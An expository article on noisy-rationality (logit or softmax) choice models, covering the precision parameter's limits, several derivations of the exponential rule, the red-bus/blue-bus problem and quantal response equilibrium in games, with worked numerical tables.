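# Noisy-rationality models: how one parameter spans random and fully optimal choice

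## The choice rule and its precision parameter

Noisy-rationality models describe agents who choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. Economists and psychologists use them to model choices such as bets, routes to work and moves in a game. A precision parameter sets how closely choices follow payoffs. At zero, the agent picks at random. As precision grows without bound, the probability of choosing a best action approaches one.

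Noisy-rationality models start from the observation that people offered the same pair of gambles twice often choose differently the second time. A theory in which everyone always takes the better option cannot explain this unless the person is exactly indifferent between the gambles. People also waver most when the options are nearly equal in value, and they seldom pass up a large gain for a small one.

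In early experiments on perception, psychologists asked subjects to compare the strength of two lights or two sounds. Answers followed the difference in intensity but became partly random when the difference was small, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey recount in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018). The work of Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959) grew out of such experiments and treated choice itself as probabilistic.

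In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden turned the idea into a statistical tool and interpreted it differently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot observe. A commuter takes the bus for reasons that no survey records, for example, and those reasons look like noise to the analyst. The two interpretations can share a formula, but under McFadden's, a commuter who faced the same morning again would choose differently only if the hidden reasons had changed, while the psychologists' interpretation allows the choice to change even if they had not.

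McFadden tested the method on BART, the San Francisco rail system, before it opened. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that his team forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. He added that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. The close match is therefore weaker evidence for the details of the model than it seems.

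### From best responses to noisy ones

The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A coin flip for 6 or nothing has an expected payoff of 3. Payoffs can be money, or utilities that already reflect the agent's attitude toward risk. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what the agent expects the other players to do. For someone deciding alone, it is the best action available.

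Being unpredictable sometimes helps a player, so game theory also allows mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. A mixed strategy is a best response if every action it plays with positive probability is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

A noisily rational agent sometimes takes an action that is strictly worse than another available one, whereas players who randomise in a Nash equilibrium do not. In a lopsided version of matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. The first wins 4 points if both pick heads and 1 point if both pick tails, and the second wins 1 point whenever the picks differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player picks heads half the time and the second picks heads one time in five. Against that second player, heads earns the first player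 an average of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 points and tails earns 1 × 4/5 = 0.8, so the first player gains nothing by switching. The first player's even split leaves the second player indifferent too, so neither makes a mistake by randomising.

The usual way to write this down is the logit choice rule. If action i has expected payoff uᵢ and there are n actions, the agent chooses i with probability

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / [exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂) + … + exp(λuₙ)]

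where λ, the precision, is zero or positive. The rule also goes by the names softmax and Boltzmann choice, and other authors write the precision as β, inverse temperature, η or 1/μ. There are several separate arguments for the exponential form, but its effect is easiest to see in numbers.

Suppose the agent can take the coin flip for 6 or nothing, accept a sure payment of 2, or walk away with nothing. The expected payoffs are 3, 2 and 0. At λ = 1, the three exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 28.47, gives the probabilities. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ. Its last two columns give the mean and variance of the expected payoff when the agent chooses an action according to the rule. The variance does not include the randomness of the coin flip itself.

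| λ | P(payoff 3) | P(payoff 2) | P(payoff 0) | Mean payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 2.303 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 2.635 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 2.875 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | 2.993 | 0.007 |

### The two limits

As λ falls to 0, every exponent λuᵢ goes to 0 and every exponential goes to 1, so the probability of each of the n actions approaches 1/n, whatever the payoffs.

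For the upper limit, let u* be the highest expected payoff and let m be the number of actions that reach it. Divide the top and bottom of the rule by exp(λu*). The probability of action i becomes

P(i) = exp(−λ(u* − uᵢ)) / [m + the sum of exp(−λ(u* − uⱼ)) over all worse actions j]

Each worse action has a positive gap u* − uⱼ, so its exponential shrinks to 0 as λ grows, and the denominator tends to m, the number of best actions. The numerator for a best action is exactly 1, so its probability tends to 1/m, while the probability of any other action tends to 0. If there is a single best action, the agent in the limit chooses it with certainty, like the fully deterministic agent of traditional economics. If several actions tie for best, the agent divides its choices evenly among them, although any other split among them would be equally optimal.

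The even split at λ = 0 also follows from how the rule is defined. Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, studies a more general version that multiplies each exponential by a starting weight. At zero precision, the agent chooses in proportion to those weights, which are all equal in the logit rule. Friedrich also allows negative values of the parameter, where the agent favours bad actions and, as the parameter goes to minus infinity, always picks the worst.

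By the same algebra, the odds of choosing a worse action over a best one are exp(−λ × payoff gap), so they fall exponentially as λ rises. At λ = 1 in the example, the sure payment of 2 has a gap of 1 and odds of about 0.37, while walking away has a gap of 3 and odds of about 0.05. Doubling λ squares both odds.

With only two actions, the rule gives the first action a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−λx)), where x is its payoff advantage over the second. This probability follows an S-shaped curve in x and equals one half when the payoffs are equal. Goeree and colleagues draw the curve for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. At an advantage of 5, the better action has a probability of about 0.73 when λ = 0.2 and more than 0.9999 when λ = 2, where the curve is steeper.

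Whether a given λ is "high" depends on the gaps in value between the agent's actions. To choose the better of two actions 99% of the time, the agent needs λ × gap to be about 4.6, so λ must be about 4.6 if the gap is 1 and about 460 if the gap is 0.01. An agent with the same λ can therefore choose almost perfectly in one decision and almost at random in another.

The agent also loses the least from a mistake when the payoffs are close. An action whose payoff is d below the best lowers the agent's mean payoff by at most d × exp(−λd), which is small when d is either tiny or large. This bound peaks at d = 1/λ, where it equals about 0.37/λ. With n actions, the mean payoff therefore falls short of the best payoff by at most 0.37(n − 1)/λ, whatever the payoffs are. In the example at λ = 1, the actual shortfall is 0.365. The smaller mistake, taking the sure 2, accounts for 0.259 of it, and the larger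 one, walking away, accounts for the rest.

### Why more precision never lowers the expected payoff

In the table the mean payoff rises with every step up in λ. This holds for any set of payoffs. Write ū for the mean payoff under the rule. Differentiating the rule with respect to λ gives

dP(i)/dλ = P(i) × (uᵢ − ū)

As the precision parameter rises, an action gains probability if its payoff is above the current mean, ū, and loses probability if its payoff is below it. The mean payoff is the sum of P(i)uᵢ, so its derivative with respect to precision is the sum of P(i)uᵢ(uᵢ − ū). This equals the mean of the squared payoffs minus the square of the mean, which is the variance of the payoff under the rule. Friedrich reaches the same result by differentiating the logarithm of the rule's denominator twice. Since variance is never negative, the expected payoff never falls as precision rises, and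 it stays flat only if all the actions have the same payoff.

The variance column in the table therefore also gives the slope of the mean payoff with respect to λ. This slope falls from 1.556 at λ = 0 to 0.007 at λ = 5, so extra precision raises the mean payoff most when the agent has little precision.

As λ rises, the probability of a second-best action can increase before it falls. At λ = 0 the mean payoff is 1.667, so the sure payment of 2 is above average, and a little precision makes the agent more likely to choose it. Its probability rises from 0.333 to a peak of about 0.346 near λ = 0.23, where the mean payoff reaches 2, then falls. Someone who observed only how often the agent took the sure payment could mistake a rise in precision for a stronger preference for that payment.

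The discussion so far concerns one agent facing fixed payoffs. When two players interact, both can earn less if both become more precise. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate, so more precise players defect more often and can both lose by it. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium between such noisy players.

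### A precision means nothing without a payoff unit

The exponent λu must be a pure number, so λ has units of one over payoff. If payoffs are in dollars, λ is "per dollar". Only the product λu enters the rule, so multiplying every payoff by 4 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 4. For the same reason, λ = 1 with payoffs in dollars describes the same agent as λ = 0.01 with payoffs in cents.

This matters when comparing estimates. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, retraces how McKelvey and Palfrey fitted λ to data from the lopsided matching-pennies game described above. They first converted the points into 1982 US cents. The experiment had used different exchange rates for the two players, so a point was worth 0.2785 cents to the first and 1.1141 cents to the second, four times as much. For the first 16 rounds, the fitted precision was about 1.85 per 1982 cent. The same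 estimate, and so the same degree of rationality, is about 0.51 per point for the first player, 2.06 per point for the second, and 185 per dollar.

Changing the unit of payoff does not affect the rule's predictions if λ is converted to match, but changing the stakes while λ stays fixed does. If the payoffs in the example rise to 12, 8 and 0 and λ stays at 1, the predicted probability of the best action rises from 0.705 to 0.982. This prediction can be wrong. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) reports a test on games with two actions per player, where the logit model implies that play should shift with the size of the payoffs even though the Nash equilibrium does not change. The data gave this prediction little support, and a version of the model that let players differ fitted significantly better. A λ measured at one level of stakes may therefore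 be a poor guide to behaviour at another, even after the units are converted correctly.

### Trembles and Luce's ratio rule

One simpler way to add noise to choice is the tremble, an error that the agent makes with a fixed probability, however much payoff the error loses. In the simplest version, the agent picks uniformly at random among all the actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the best one. In the three-action example, setting ε to about 0.442 gives the best action a probability of 0.705, the same as under the logit rule at λ = 1. But the other two actions now have a probability of 0.147 each, so the agent is as likely to choose the action that pays 0 as the one that pays 2. The mean payoff is 2.41, compared with 2.64 under the logit rule.

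Trembles also make behaviour change abruptly when the best action changes. Raising the sure payment from 2 to 2.99 has no effect on the trembling agent's choices. Raising it to 3.01 makes it the best action, and the probability of choosing it rises from 0.147 to 0.705. Under the logit rule at λ = 1, that probability is about 0.49 at both 2.99 and 3.01. If mistakes that lose little are more common than mistakes that lose a lot, a fixed error rate omits the pattern the model is meant to capture.

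Luce's ratio rule gives each action a probability equal to its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs, so payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 lead to probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Goeree and colleagues point out two drawbacks. First, the rule fails when payoffs can be negative. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the example gives "probabilities" of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Second, adding a constant to make every payoff positive changes the probabilities. Adding 10 to each original payoff gives 0.371, 0.343 and 0.286, which is close to random choice, although the agent has as much to gain from choosing well as before. In standard game theory, adding a constant to every payoff does not change best responses or Nash equilibria.

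The logit rule passes both tests. Exponentials are positive whatever the sign of the payoff, and adding a constant c to every payoff multiplies every exponential by exp(λc), which cancels. The drawback is that, unlike the ratio rule, it depends on the units of the payoffs. Under the ratio rule, payoffs of 12, 8 and 0 still give probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. We can add a precision parameter to the ratio rule by raising each payoff to the power λ before dividing. At λ = 2, the example then gives 0.692, 0.308 and 0. For positive payoffs, this modified rule is the logit rule applied to the logarithms of the payoffs. An agent that follows it responds to proportional differences, so choosing between 2 and 1 is as easy as choosing between 200 and 100, while a logit agent with a fixed λ finds the second choice far easier.

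## Theory: why the choice rule might have this form

Under the logit rule, the odds of choosing a better action over a worse one grow exponentially with the gap between their payoffs. Many other rules also favour better actions, so the exponential form needs justification. Researchers have derived it from five starting points: consistency in the odds, random errors in payoffs, the cost of controlling one's actions, the cost of information, and the gradual build-up of evidence. The meaning of λ differs across these derivations, as does the behaviour they imply when λ is zero.

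### Consistent odds

Suppose the odds of one action over another depend only on the difference between their payoffs, and rise with it. Write ψ(d) for the odds at a difference of d. Now take three actions, where a beats b by d₁ and b beats c by d₂. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, because b's probability cancels. So

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

If a payoff difference of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a difference of 2 must give 9 to 1, and a difference of one half must give √3 to 1. Repeating the argument determines ψ at every fraction, and because ψ is increasing, those values determine it everywhere else. The only solution is ψ(d) = exp(λd), which is the logit rule. The parameter λ is the natural logarithm of the odds at a payoff difference of 1, or about 1.10 in this example.

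The argument needs the third action because, with only two, any increasing curve satisfies its assumptions, including the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. Under that curve, the odds of choosing the better action are about 5.3 to 1 when the values differ by one standard deviation and 43 to 1 when they differ by two. If those odds also held among three actions spaced one standard deviation apart, the odds of choosing the best over the worst would have to equal the product of the two one-step odds. That product is 5.3 × 5.3, or about 28, which contradicts the 43 to 1 that the curve gives for a difference of two.

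The starting condition combines two claims. The first is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two actions do not depend on which other actions are available. Luce built his 1959 theory on it. IIA alone implies only that each action has a fixed score and that the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their scores. Luce's ratio rule, which uses payoffs as scores, therefore satisfies IIA too. The second claim is that only payoff differences matter, which rules out the ratio rule.

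Trembles violate IIA. In the earlier three-action example, the trembling agent was as likely to walk away with nothing as to take the sure payment of 2. Without the coin flip, the sure payment is the best action, and its odds over walking away rise from 1 to about 3.5. Under the logit rule at λ = 1, those odds are 7.4 with or without the coin flip.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, extends the argument to sequential decisions, where each action brings an immediate reward and leads to a new state with its own menu of actions. To compare actions now, the agent has to know what it is worth to reach a state in which it will choose noisily. An obvious answer is the mean payoff of the noisy choice. Pitis derives a higher figure:

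value of a state = (1/λ) × log[exp(λu₁) + … + exp(λuₙ)]

where uᵢ is the immediate reward of action i plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows. This value equals the mean payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of the choice. Entropy, the sum of −P(i) log P(i) over all actions, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log n if it picks evenly among n. At λ = 1, a state with two actions worth 3 each is therefore worth 3 + log 2, or about 3.69.

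In standard expected-utility theory, a random draw between two things worth 3 is worth 3. Pitis argues that the standard theory applies to chance, where the environment determines the outcome. An agent making a choice could still do something else, and Pitis assigns value to that freedom.

The size of the bonus comes from Pitis's Value IIA assumption, under which an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Valuing a menu by its mean payoff violates this condition, because removing one of several equally good actions loses no value, yet each action has probability 1/2 when there are two and 1/3 when there are three. Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption on which much of the proof depends, and that the axioms do not explain why having a choice is valuable. The value formula therefore has a weaker foundation than the choice rule,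 which needs only the argument about odds.

In a sequential problem, low precision can cause mistakes and can also leave the value equation with no finite solution. Pitis gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, while the risky one gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. A perfect optimiser always takes the safe action, so the state has a value of 20. A noisy agent sometimes takes the risky action, and when λ is below about 0.38, there is no finite solution. If every action discounts the future, a finite solution always exists, and Pitis shows that the agent's actual return then never falls as λ rises, as in a single choice.

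### Random errors in payoffs

McFadden's commuters always take the option they like best, but the analyst sees only some of their reasons. A random-utility model represents this by giving each action a score, uᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random term, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The logit rule follows if the random terms are separate draws from the same Gumbel distribution, and so independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The Gumbel is a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, and the probability that a draw is at most x is exp(−exp(−λx)).

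To see why, write S for the sum of exp(λuⱼ) over all actions, which is the denominator of the logit rule. The probability that action j's score is below t is exp(−exp(λuⱼ) × exp(−λt)). Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every score is below t:

exp(−S × exp(−λt))

This is the same Gumbel curve, shifted to the right by (1/λ) log S. The highest of several Gumbel scores is thus also Gumbel, and the course notebook *Emax operator and generalized entropy of choice* builds its treatment of the logit model on this property. Differentiating with respect to t gives the density of the highest score, λS exp(−λt) exp(−S exp(−λt)). The part of this density from cases where action i scores highest has exp(λuᵢ) in place of the first S. Action i's share of the density is therefore its logit probability, exp(λuᵢ)/S, at every value of t. The shift, (1/λ) log S, is also Pitis's formula for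 the value of a state.

In this derivation, a higher λ means smaller errors. Their standard deviation is π/(λ√6), or about 1.28/λ. At λ = 1, the typical error is larger than the gap of 1 between the coin flip and the sure payment in the earlier example. A low λ means that much of what matters to people is missing from the data, on McFadden's interpretation, or that people evaluate their options badly, on the psychologists'.

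The derivation leaves open why the errors should follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott (1977) proved a converse, that with three or more actions and i.i.d. errors, IIA holds only if the errors are Gumbel. Assuming Gumbel errors therefore amounts to assuming IIA, and the derivation is no more general than the axioms. Matějka and McKay (2015) remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for this distribution. Pitis sketches one possible reason, that repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates can produce approximately Gumbel errors, but adds that making this exact would require further assumptions about the noise.

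A sum of many small influences would tend towards a normal distribution instead. For two actions, this changes the choice probabilities only slightly. With errors of the same standard deviation and λ = 1, a payoff advantage of 1 gives the better action a probability of 73% under Gumbel errors and 71% under normal ones. The relative difference is greater for large mistakes. At an advantage of 5, the worse action has a probability of 0.7% under Gumbel errors and 0.3% under normal ones.

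### The cost of controlling one's actions

An agent may know exactly which action is best and still slip when carrying it out. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, assume that avoiding such slips takes effort, and subtract the disutility of that effort from the agent's payoff. In the version that leads to the logit rule, an agent who makes no effort picks uniformly at random, and the cost of control is (log n − entropy)/λ. Since log n is a constant, the agent chooses probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to maximise

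p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ + entropy/λ

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Attach a Lagrange multiplier ν to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero:

uᵢ − (log pᵢ + 1)/λ − ν = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives exp(λuᵢ) × exp(−1 − λν). The second factor is the same for every action, so it cancels when we divide by the total, leaving the logit rule. The solution is a maximum because entropy is concave in the probabilities. Every action keeps some positive probability, because reducing a very small probability to zero would lower the entropy term by more than it could raise expected utility.

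In the example with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, perfect control at λ = 1 has a cost of log 3, or about 1.10, and leaves a net payoff of 1.90. Random choice has no control cost and earns 1.67. The logit probabilities earn 2.635 at a cost of 0.385, for a net payoff of 2.25, so the agent has good reason to tolerate some mistakes. In this derivation 1/λ scales the cost of control, so an agent with a low λ may be competent but face a difficult task.

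The agent's starting probabilities need not be uniform. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs*, measure the cost by relative entropy, or how far the agent's final probabilities are from its starting ones. The resulting choice rule is the weighted logit rule that Friedrich studies, with the starting probabilities as the weights. An agent with a very high information-processing cost might therefore fall back on a habit of always taking the same action.

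Replacing entropy with another penalty changes the rule. If the penalty is the sum of the squared probabilities divided by 2λ, the same calculation gives probabilities that rise linearly with payoff, except that actions with low enough payoffs get zero. At λ = 0.5, payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 get probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If a second action worth 3 is added, the two best actions get 0.5 each and the action worth 2 gets 0. The odds of choosing the original best action over the action worth 2 rise from 3 to infinity, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

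Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study this wider family, in which agents maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear function of the probabilities. They characterise the family by a condition that generalises Luce's IIA. Pitis reports their related result that, among costs that are summed over actions, only entropy satisfies IIA itself. The exponential comes from the choice of entropy, and the Lagrange multiplier is a routine step in the derivation.

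### The cost of finding out the payoffs

Matějka and McKay start from an agent who has prior beliefs about the payoffs but does not know them. Before acting, the agent can gather any information it likes, but it gives up c units of payoff for each unit by which its uncertainty falls on average. Entropy again measures the uncertainty. Matějka and McKay justify this measure with an agent who learns by asking yes-or-no questions and gives up a fixed amount of payoff for each one, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in entropy. Economists call this approach rational inattention.

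An efficient agent never pays to distinguish between two findings that would lead it to the same action. Its research therefore reduces to a recommendation of one action, and its problem is to decide how likely each recommendation should be for each possible set of payoffs. The Lagrange calculation then gives

P(i, given payoffs v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/c) / [P₁⁰ exp(v₁/c) + … + Pₙ⁰ exp(vₙ/c)]

where vᵢ is the actual payoff of action i and Pᵢ⁰ is the overall probability of choosing it, averaged over all the payoffs the agent considers possible. The precision λ is 1/c. (Matějka and McKay use the letter λ for the cost, so a high λ in their paper means a noisy agent.) If the actions look alike beforehand, every Pᵢ⁰ equals 1/n and the plain logit rule follows, whatever the agent's other beliefs.

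Matějka and McKay (2011), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, solves a case in which the two actions do not look alike. One pays a fixed amount, and the other pays either 1 or 0. Suppose the fixed amount is 0.5 and the uncertain action pays 1 with probability 3/4. The table compares how often the agent takes the uncertain action under this solution and under the plain logit rule with the same λ.

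| Cost c | λ = 1/c | Inattentive agent, action pays 1 | Inattentive agent, action pays 0 | Plain logit, action pays 1 | Plain logit, action pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.998 | 0.020 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.973 | 0.395 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.985 | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Once c passes about 0.455, the agent stops collecting information and always takes the uncertain action, because its expected payoff is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the other action. This agent is completely predictable, whereas a plain logit agent at λ = 0 picks each action with equal probability. Neither agent responds to the actual payoffs, so λ = 0 always means insensitivity, but whether it also means randomness depends on how the choice rule is derived.

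*Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) adds a penalty when the agent's overall choice frequencies depart from a fixed default distribution. As a second parameter varies, the model ranges from Matějka and McKay's to one in which the default distribution replaces the overall probabilities in the formula. If the default is uniform, the latter is the plain logit rule, which includes random choice at one end of its range.

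Rational inattention and plain logit models make different predictions when people can decline an offer. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) fits a rational inattention model to workers choosing short tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. At the estimated information costs, the average probability of taking a task is 2.62%. In simulations, it rises to 8.90% if those costs halve and to 12.87% if information is free. In this model, workers who find a task hard to assess mostly pass it over, whereas a plain logit model would push them towards taking it half the time.

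Costly information can also make an existing action more likely to be chosen when a new one is added. Suppose the uncertain action pays 1 with probability only 1/4, and c is 0.5. The agent takes the certain 0.5 and never investigates. Now add a third action that pays 10 whenever the uncertain one pays 0, and loses 10 otherwise. Finding out which case holds is now worthwhile. If the agent learns that the third action would lose 10, it also knows that the uncertain action pays 1, so it takes the uncertain action. The overall probability of choosing that action rises from 0 to about 1/4. No random-utility model allows this, because adding a new score can't make an existing action's score the highest if it wasn't already.

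Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, nevertheless prove that every random-utility model with additive errors matches some rational-inattention model, given a suitable information cost. This is consistent with the point above because the match builds the overall choice probabilities into the payoffs, and those probabilities change when the menu or the agent's beliefs change. Choices from a single menu can therefore look the same whether they come from hidden tastes or costly information. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, show that even an analyst who knows the information costs can rule out almost no pattern of choice from one menu without also knowing something about the agent's utilities. Choices across several menus are more informative.

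### Accumulating evidence

Psychologists often model a quick choice between two actions as a noisy running tally of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, the tally starts at 0 and drifts at an average rate of k × (u₁ − u₂), with random jitter of variance σ² per unit of time. The agent takes action 1 if the tally reaches B first and action 2 if it reaches −B first. The constant k is the agent's sensitivity to payoffs, and B is its caution.

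The probability of reaching B first follows from a short argument. Write X for the tally and m for the drift, and consider the quantity exp(−2mX/σ²). The drift lowers its average exactly as fast as the jitter raises it, so the average stays at its starting value of 1. When the agent decides, X is either B, with probability p, or −B, with probability 1 − p. Therefore

p × exp(−2mB/σ²) + (1 − p) × exp(2mB/σ²) = 1

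and solving for p gives 1/(1 + exp(−2mB/σ²)). Substituting k × (u₁ − u₂) for m turns this into the logit rule for two actions, with

λ = 2kB/σ²

In models of reaction time that combine drift with random noise, the exponential follows from those two components, without any assumption about IIA, Gumbel errors or entropy. Friedrich credits Ortega and Braun with connecting the precision constant to these models.

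Caution takes time. With k and σ both equal to 1 and a payoff gap of 1, the model gives the following values.

| Caution B | λ | P(better action) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 1.93 |

An agent can thus raise its own λ by waiting for more evidence, and a deadline that makes it less cautious lowers λ. Response times, which the other derivations do not use, provide a second source of data on precision. As B shrinks to zero, the agent decides on noise alone and picks each action half the time. A tally that starts closer to one boundary favours that action even when the payoffs are equal, so choice at the low end is again uniformly random only if the agent has no initial bias.

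The result holds only if drift is proportional to the payoff difference and the boundaries stay fixed while the agent deliberates. It also covers only two actions. For three or more, the modeller has to decide how several tallies jointly determine the choice, and the resulting probabilities need not follow the logit rule.

### The red bus and the blue bus

IIA is a premise of the argument about odds, and i.i.d. Gumbel errors and the entropy cost of control both imply it. Debreu criticised it in 1960 with an example that is now usually told with buses. A commuter is indifferent between a red bus and a train and takes each half the time. The operator then adds a blue bus that is identical to the red one apart from its colour. Under IIA, the odds between the train and the red bus stay at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three options must have a probability of 1/3.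 The predicted share of bus trips therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A more sensible prediction is 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus.

No value of λ avoids this problem when the payoffs are equal, but a high λ reduces it when they differ. Suppose the train is worth 1 more than either bus. Adding the blue bus cuts the train's probability from 0.73 to 0.58 at λ = 1, but only from 0.993 to 0.987 at λ = 5.

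The logit rule's bias toward duplicated options grows with the number of duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability in total and the one distinct answer 9%.

The random-utility model is wrong to treat the errors for the two buses as independent, because someone who dislikes traffic has the same unobserved reason to avoid both. In the model of costly control, the mistake comes from a uniform starting distribution that counts each colour as a separate action. Starting probabilities of 1/2 for the other option and 1/4 for each bus would remove it.

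The rational inattention model handles the example without modification. Matějka and McKay prove that an agent who knows in advance that two actions always pay the same treats them as one, so the train keeps its probability and the buses share the rest. They also vary the correlation between the buses' payoffs. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, which pays 1, or slow, which pays 0, and the train always pays 0.5. If the buses always run at the same speed, the agent takes the train half the time overall. If one bus is fast exactly when the other is slow, one of them always pays more than the train, and the agent never takes the train, although all three options have the same expected payoff. In this model the odds between two actions still do not depend on the realised payoff of a third, but they can depend on what the agent knew beforehand.

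The standard repair within the logit family is the nested logit model, which McFadden published in 1978. The modeller sorts similar actions into groups. Within a group, the agent follows the logit rule with a precision λ_w. The group as a whole has the value

I = (1/λ_w) × log[the sum of exp(λ_w uⱼ) over the actions j in the group]

and the agent chooses between groups by applying the logit rule to these values, with a precision λ_b. If λ_b equals λ_w, the model reduces to the plain logit rule. If λ_b is smaller, similar actions take probability mainly from each other.

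If all three vehicles have the same payoff and the two buses form one group, the group's value exceeds the train's by (log 2)/λ_w. The odds of choosing a bus over the train are therefore 2 to the power λ_b/λ_w.

| λ_b/λ_w | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.259 |
| approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

In random-utility terms, the ratio reflects how much of the error the buses share. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between their errors. Fosgerau and colleagues show that nested logit can also come from costly information, if the agent learns something about similar actions when it learns about one of them.

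The repair requires the modeller to know the groups beforehand, which is easy for buses and trains but much harder for job offers or strategies in a game. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, instead propose a rule in which the agent first draws an attribute, such as being a bus, and then picks an option that has it. They prove that such rules are essentially equivalent to maximising random utility, so the added flexibility makes them much less specific than the logit rule.

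### Where the value of λ comes from

The axiomatic, random-error and control-cost derivations of the exponential rule each depend on an assumption about as strong as the rule itself. The axioms include independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the random-error derivation assumes Gumbel errors, and the control-cost derivation assumes an entropy cost. Given the derivations' other premises, each of these assumptions implies the other two. The derivations show what a logit modeller has to believe, but they do little to explain why anyone would behave that way.

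Drift-diffusion comes closer to explaining the rule because it describes a process that produces the exponential form, though only for two actions. Rational inattention explains the rule for more than two actions when they look alike beforehand, and predicts how choices depart from it when they do not. Its weak point is the assumed entropy cost, which the argument about yes-or-no questions supports but does not prove.

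The axioms allow any positive λ, and Pitis states that no axiomatisation determines its value. The other derivations tie λ to things that could change, such as the price of information or the agent's caution, so it is risky to treat λ as a fixed trait of a person.

The effect of higher stakes depends on whether the agent can buy more information. If information has a fixed price, quadrupling every payoff has the same effect as cutting that price to a quarter. The agent learns more and chooses better, as the logit rule predicts with a constant λ. Matějka and McKay also mention a version in which the agent has a fixed capacity for information and cannot buy more. Quadrupling the payoffs then leaves the best use of that capacity unchanged, so the agent makes the same choices and its λ per dollar falls to a quarter. This version would fit the earlier finding that play in simple games responded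 less to the size of the payoffs than a constant λ implies.

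## Theory: games between noisy players and the limit of full rationality

When a person makes a decision that involves no one else, their errors harm only them and don't change the payoffs of the available actions. In a game, one player's errors change what is best for the others. A tennis player whose opponent often mishits backhands should aim at the backhand side more often, and the opponent may then do better by standing further to that side. A model of noisy players therefore has to determine everyone's choice probabilities together.

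### Beliefs that match behaviour

McKelvey and Palfrey require players' beliefs about each other to be correct. A list of choice probabilities gives one probability for each action of each player. If the players expect each other to follow a given list, those beliefs determine the expected payoff of every action. A quantal response function then turns these payoffs into a new list of choice probabilities. This function can be any smooth rule that gives better actions higher probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a list for which the new probabilities equal the original ones, so every player responds noisily to correct beliefs about the others' noisy play.

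When every player uses the logit choice rule, the equilibrium is a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The formula is the same as for a single agent, but each expected payoff now depends on the other players' probabilities, which depend in turn on the player's own. A Nash equilibrium is circular in the same way, but its players choose best responses instead of noisy ones.

Goeree and colleagues give an example with Luce's ratio rule. Two players each choose between two locations. The first is worth V minus the probability p that the other player goes there, and the second is always worth 0.5. In equilibrium, p must equal (V − p)/(V − p + 0.5). If V is 1, the solution is p = 0.5, because both locations are then worth 0.5. If the players instead believed that p was 0.9, they would value the first location at only 0.1 and go there one time in six, so their belief would be wrong.

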